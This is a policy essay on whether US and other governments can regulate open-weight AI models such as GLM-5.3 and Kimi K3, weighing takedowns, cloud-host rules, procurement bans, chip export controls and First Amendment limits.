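Leaving the decision to closed competitors would be no better, because they also have a stake in it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that such models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". A public body has less to gain either way. Özcan and colleagues want government institutes like AISI to lead in setting thresholds and test methods, because formal international standards take too long. The joint test of Kimi K3 showed that such institutes can work fast enough, but Moonshot didn't need their approval to release the model.

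## Whether rules can reach public and foreign weights

Even a law requiring approval might not have stopped Moonshot, which is based in Beijing. Opponents of regulation often conclude from cases like this that rules for open models are futile. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people copy them everywhere and nobody can recall the copies.
2. The strongest open-weight models come from China.
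3. A country can bind only its own developers.
4. So rules in one country burden its own developers and leave the danger where it was.

The first premise is true, as Özcan and colleagues stress. The second is true for now. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese, among the capable open models. Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab publish American ones, but in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) judges them worse than their Chinese rivals. The third premise is doubtful, because a government can also regulate the sites that distribute a model, the companies that run it, the businesses that use it and the firms that sell chips to its developer.

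An article in Just Security, an American publication on law and security, goes further and argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China, and that governments, universities and start-ups around the world would build on Chinese models instead. That is a good objection to a ban, but a rule requiring Meta to test its next open model for a few weeks would have much less effect, if any, on which models a foreign university downloads.

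### Developers before release

A government has the most control over a developer in its own country that hasn't yet published its weights. In September 2026, US senators were negotiating a bill that would use this control. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require companies to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators, who included the Senate majority leader, John Thune, had not settled how much power the government would have.

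Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models this advanced. Their leading models are closed, so the bill as described would hardly affect American open developers today, though it would affect one that caught up.

Chinese developers answer mainly to Beijing, and the futility objection usually assumes that Beijing will let them publish whatever they like. A commentary in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States shouldn't regulate because China won't. Some evidence supports the commentary's view. In July, China's commerce ministry was reportedly talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) about tighter export controls, which might include limits on sending weights abroad, according to the consultancy Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*,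 reads Beijing's proposal for new controls as a sign that it can cut off the supply of open models but isn't doing so now.

Such controls might not make anyone safer. Trivium China describes Beijing as trying to balance competitiveness, security and controllability, and a ministry that cared mostly about competitiveness could hold back a harmless model and allow the release of a dangerous one. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that President Xi Jinping was still encouraging open source in a speech on 17 July. But if China did start to keep its best weights at home, the second premise would soon be out of date.

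Foreign governments also gain some leverage when Chinese developers try to make money abroad. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires large resellers to sign a separate agreement, so a government could bar its cloud companies from signing one unless Moonshot had submitted the model for testing. That threat would matter less to a developer that can survive without the revenue. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China describes leading Chinese developers as sustaining heavy losses with the help of state funds and subsidised computing.

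### Hosts and the removal of GPT-4chan

Many of the sites that distribute models are easier for Western governments to reach. Hugging Face removed GPT-4chan, the hate-speech model that Harris cites, but only after more than 1,500 downloads. The removal stopped further downloads from the site, but anyone with a copy could still upload it elsewhere.

The number of copies downloaded before a model is removed depends on how fast the host acts. GLM-5.3 had about 94,000 downloads within eight days of its release. If a regulator had found a serious danger on the eighth day and ordered every host to remove the model, people would already have downloaded it more than 60 times as often as GPT-4chan.

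Takedowns may work slightly better against very large models. K3's 1.56-terabyte file takes about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits per second, and few volunteers would want to host it for free. But storage costs wouldn't stop a criminal group that can afford the servers to run K3.

A legal duty to remove models would mostly help with hosts that don't already remove them. It would work best against altered copies, such as those changed to never refuse a request, because a host can block them before anyone downloads them. It would work less well against an original model from a major developer, which may be downloaded more times in the first hours after release than GPT-4chan ever was.

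### Cloud services

Most people who use a model as big as K3 reach it through a company's servers, so a rule for those companies could affect more users than a rule for download sites. In July, US officials were considering a sanctions listing, security warnings, and an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American hosts of Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which cites Axios. Under that order, a company could have hosted a Chinese model only if it guaranteed that the model was secure, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*. Nobody can honestly guarantee that about any large model, so the condition would probably have worked as a ban.

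The White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries spent weeks debating options that included a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. After protests from Silicon Valley, including the industry letter, the administration backed off for now and turned to making American models more competitive. The Commerce Department had circulated draft rules against Chinese open models a year earlier, but advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked them.

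Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, which competes with Chinese models, predicted that officials would instead create enough legal uncertainty to scare regulated businesses away from those models. He also warned against frightening the largest cloud companies, because start-ups would then turn to "sketchier providers". This is a serious problem with strict rules for hosts, because Microsoft can keep logs and close a fraudster's account, while an obscure host abroad may do neither. A duty to monitor for abuse, whichever country the model comes from, would be less likely to drive careful companies out of hosting these models.

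A rule can reduce misuse even if many people get around it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people want to misuse a large open model and 80 of them need a host because they lack the hardware. If well-run hosts turn away 50 of the 80, and 30 of those find a careless host elsewhere, the other 20 give up, so the rule prevents a fifth of the misuse.

### Businesses that use Chinese models

The November report came from Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees that spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, Airbnb disclosed that it uses Alibaba's models in customer support, Anysphere that it built the main model behind its Cursor coding tool on one of Moonshot's, and DoorDash that it had deployed several families of Chinese models.

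The figure that attracted the most attention comes from OpenRouter, where 60% of Americans' token requests in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren notes the chairmen's warning that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because it misses those that companies run on their own machines. The data could also overstate their use, since OpenRouter's customers aren't typical. The figure is good evidence that Chinese models are popular with developers who compare models before choosing, but it doesn't measure their share of all American AI use.

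Price explains a lot of this. The chairmen found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through a paid service, though they didn't estimate the cost of running an open model on private servers. Airbnb also told them that closed models offered "limited flexibility".

A restriction on business use would be fairly easy to enforce against large firms, and political pressure has already had some effect. Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Smaller firms may not know whose model they are using, because a supplier can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. The chairmen therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components in a product.

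But these measures address a different danger from the one that worries Harris. A ban might protect Airbnb from a hidden flaw in Alibaba's model, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from using the same model to attack Airbnb. In the chairmen's own example of harm, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Forbidding the banks to use DeepSeek would not have prevented the attack.

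The evidence of danger to the businesses themselves is weak. The chairmen did not establish that the three firms' use of Chinese models had led to any cyberattack or leak, and Uren calls their account of the security risks "a bit handwavy". DoorDash told the chairmen that it treats a model's outputs as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering, which seems sensible with a model from any country.

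### Government buyers

A government can decide what its own agencies use without regulating anyone else. A US order made public in October bars DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. Garbarino and Moolenaar want to extend the ban to all Chinese-developed models and to work done under federal contracts. They would also remove the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them.

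These are among 12 recommendations that Smalley (2026) outlines in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The most ambitious is a national programme to build American open-weight models. Developers would get public computing power, shared evaluation facilities, federal customers, and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Uren likes the idea but expects OpenAI and Anthropic to object to the training access, which might let other companies distill their models legally. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

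Buying also gives a government influence over safety. If it supplies a developer with computing power and customers, it can ask for a safety test in return, though the developer can refuse the deal. If the programme worked, it would weaken the futility objection, because the strongest open-weight models would then be American and American law could delay or stop their release.

### Chip exports

Chip controls act earliest, because a developer needs chips before it can train a model. They can slow the training of future models but can't affect weights already public. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200-class chips to China case by case, subject to nine certifications. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that these include commitments by cloud companies not to transfer weights trained on the chips. In November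 the department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely. Mint links the rule to concern about these companies' use of overseas data centres.

The effect of chip controls on Chinese developers is hard to judge, because nobody knows what they would have trained with more chips. The News reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, concluded that China's open ecosystem lets it innovate close to the frontier despite its shortage of computing power. This doesn't show that the controls are useless, but it suggests that a government relying on them alone should expect strong Chinese models to keep appearing.

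### Why export controls fit services better than downloads

American export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad, or to share some of them with foreign nationals in the United States. The government can quickly stop a closed service by ordering its developer to cut off users, as it did with Anthropic in June.

The legal basis for that order is less certain. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a hosted model's weights stay in the United States while customers abroad use its capabilities through the cloud. Export law developed around transfers of goods, software and technical information, so it is unclear what the developer has exported. The Commerce Department's letter of 26 June, which let selected partners use Mythos again, did not settle the question.

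The practical problem is worse with published weights, because a foreign user can download them without anyone's permission and the developer has no customer to turn away. Controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, "destroying the core of open access", according to another article in Just Security. Such controls would also do little about domestic misuse.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, reflects this difference. It required a licence to send the weights of advanced closed models almost anywhere but excluded published weights. It even covered closed weights that a foreign company had trained in a facility built around American chips. A company could therefore escape the rule by publishing its model, an incentive at odds with the rule's security purpose.

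The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text is still in the federal regulations. National Law Review warned in July 2026 that officials could revive the controls on weights without notice. At the time, the Commerce Department was planning a replacement that would formally rescind the old rule.

Blacklisting a developer doesn't solve the problem either. Zhipu (Z.ai) is on the department's Entity List, which restricts the supply of American technology to the companies it names. The company still published GLM-5.3, and Americans could download it because the weights were coming into the country rather than leaving it. Blocking those downloads would take other powers, such as sanctions.

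Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The most promising chokepoints seem to be chips and unpublished weights, because licensing can still prevent their export.

### Whether model weights are speech

A law that required American developers to get permission before publishing weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that stop people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. Whether that doctrine applies depends partly on whether a file of weights counts as speech.

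American appeals courts have treated source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because they work mainly as instructions for a machine. This argument is persuasive because a programmer can read source code and disagree with how it solves a problem, but nobody can read K3's 2.8 trillion weights that way.

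A government might not need to win that argument. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law can restrict weights because of the dangerous capabilities they provide, whatever they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld similar restrictions on source code. In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online. Another Lawfare article warns, however, that courts may strike down AI rules if lawmakers aren't precise about which part of a system they are regulating.

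Vagle recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system because the question is still open. In other areas, such protections have included clear criteria, a prompt decision, access to a court and a burden of proof on the government. As Reuters described it, the Senate draft would at least let a company go to court.

The futility objection could return in such a case. Even under the more lenient test that courts use for rules about what code does, the government must show that its rule would actually reduce the harm. A developer would surely answer that people can get the same help from a Chinese model. The government would have a stronger argument if it blocked only models with a dangerous ability that no public model had yet.

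### Where the American measures stood in early December

| Measure | Where it acts | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions, a blacklist or host liability for Chinese open models (discussed in July) | Foreign developers and cloud companies | On hold, with no general ban |
| Power to block unsafe models (Senate draft, September) | Developers before release | Not law; negotiators had published no text by mid-September |
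| Exclusion of DeepSeek (order made public in October) | Federal civilian agencies | In effect |
| The House chairmen's 12 recommendations (November) | Mainly buyers, critical infrastructure and American developers | Proposals only |
| Limits on remote use of advanced chips (November) | Cloud access to chips | Announced as an interim final rule |

### Existing copies and the next release

A law can't take GLM-5.3 back from everyone who has it, but it can affect whether a developer tests its next model, filters the training data or publishes the weights at all. Because a release can't be undone, there is reason to regulate before it happens, which is roughly what Harris recommends. That permanence would support an exemption only if later models added nothing dangerous, and GLM-5.3 could already do things that GLM-5.2 could not.

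The objection is stronger when it concerns a particular harm, such as hacking. As long as Chinese developers publish the best open models for hacking, an American law that blocked a weaker American model would not deprive attackers of anything useful. This supports leniency towards the American model because it is weaker, not because it is open.

Heavy duties could also push businesses toward Chinese models, as Just Security warns. If American developers had to wait six months for a licence and Chinese ones didn't, businesses would have another reason to switch, and safety rules would cover a shrinking share of the models people use. A short government-funded test, as quick as the joint British and American test of K3, would do much less damage. A Tech Policy Press commentary similarly rejects a ban on open models but would require their developers to reduce foreseeable risks.

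The objection fails for a model that would be the first to have a dangerous ability. Suppose an American company trained a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and no open Chinese model could do the same. China's lead in open models for hacking would be irrelevant, and an American rule could keep the virus-making ability from becoming public. The rule might delay this by only a few months if a Chinese developer was close behind and China had no similar rule, so an agreement with China would make the American rule much more valuable.
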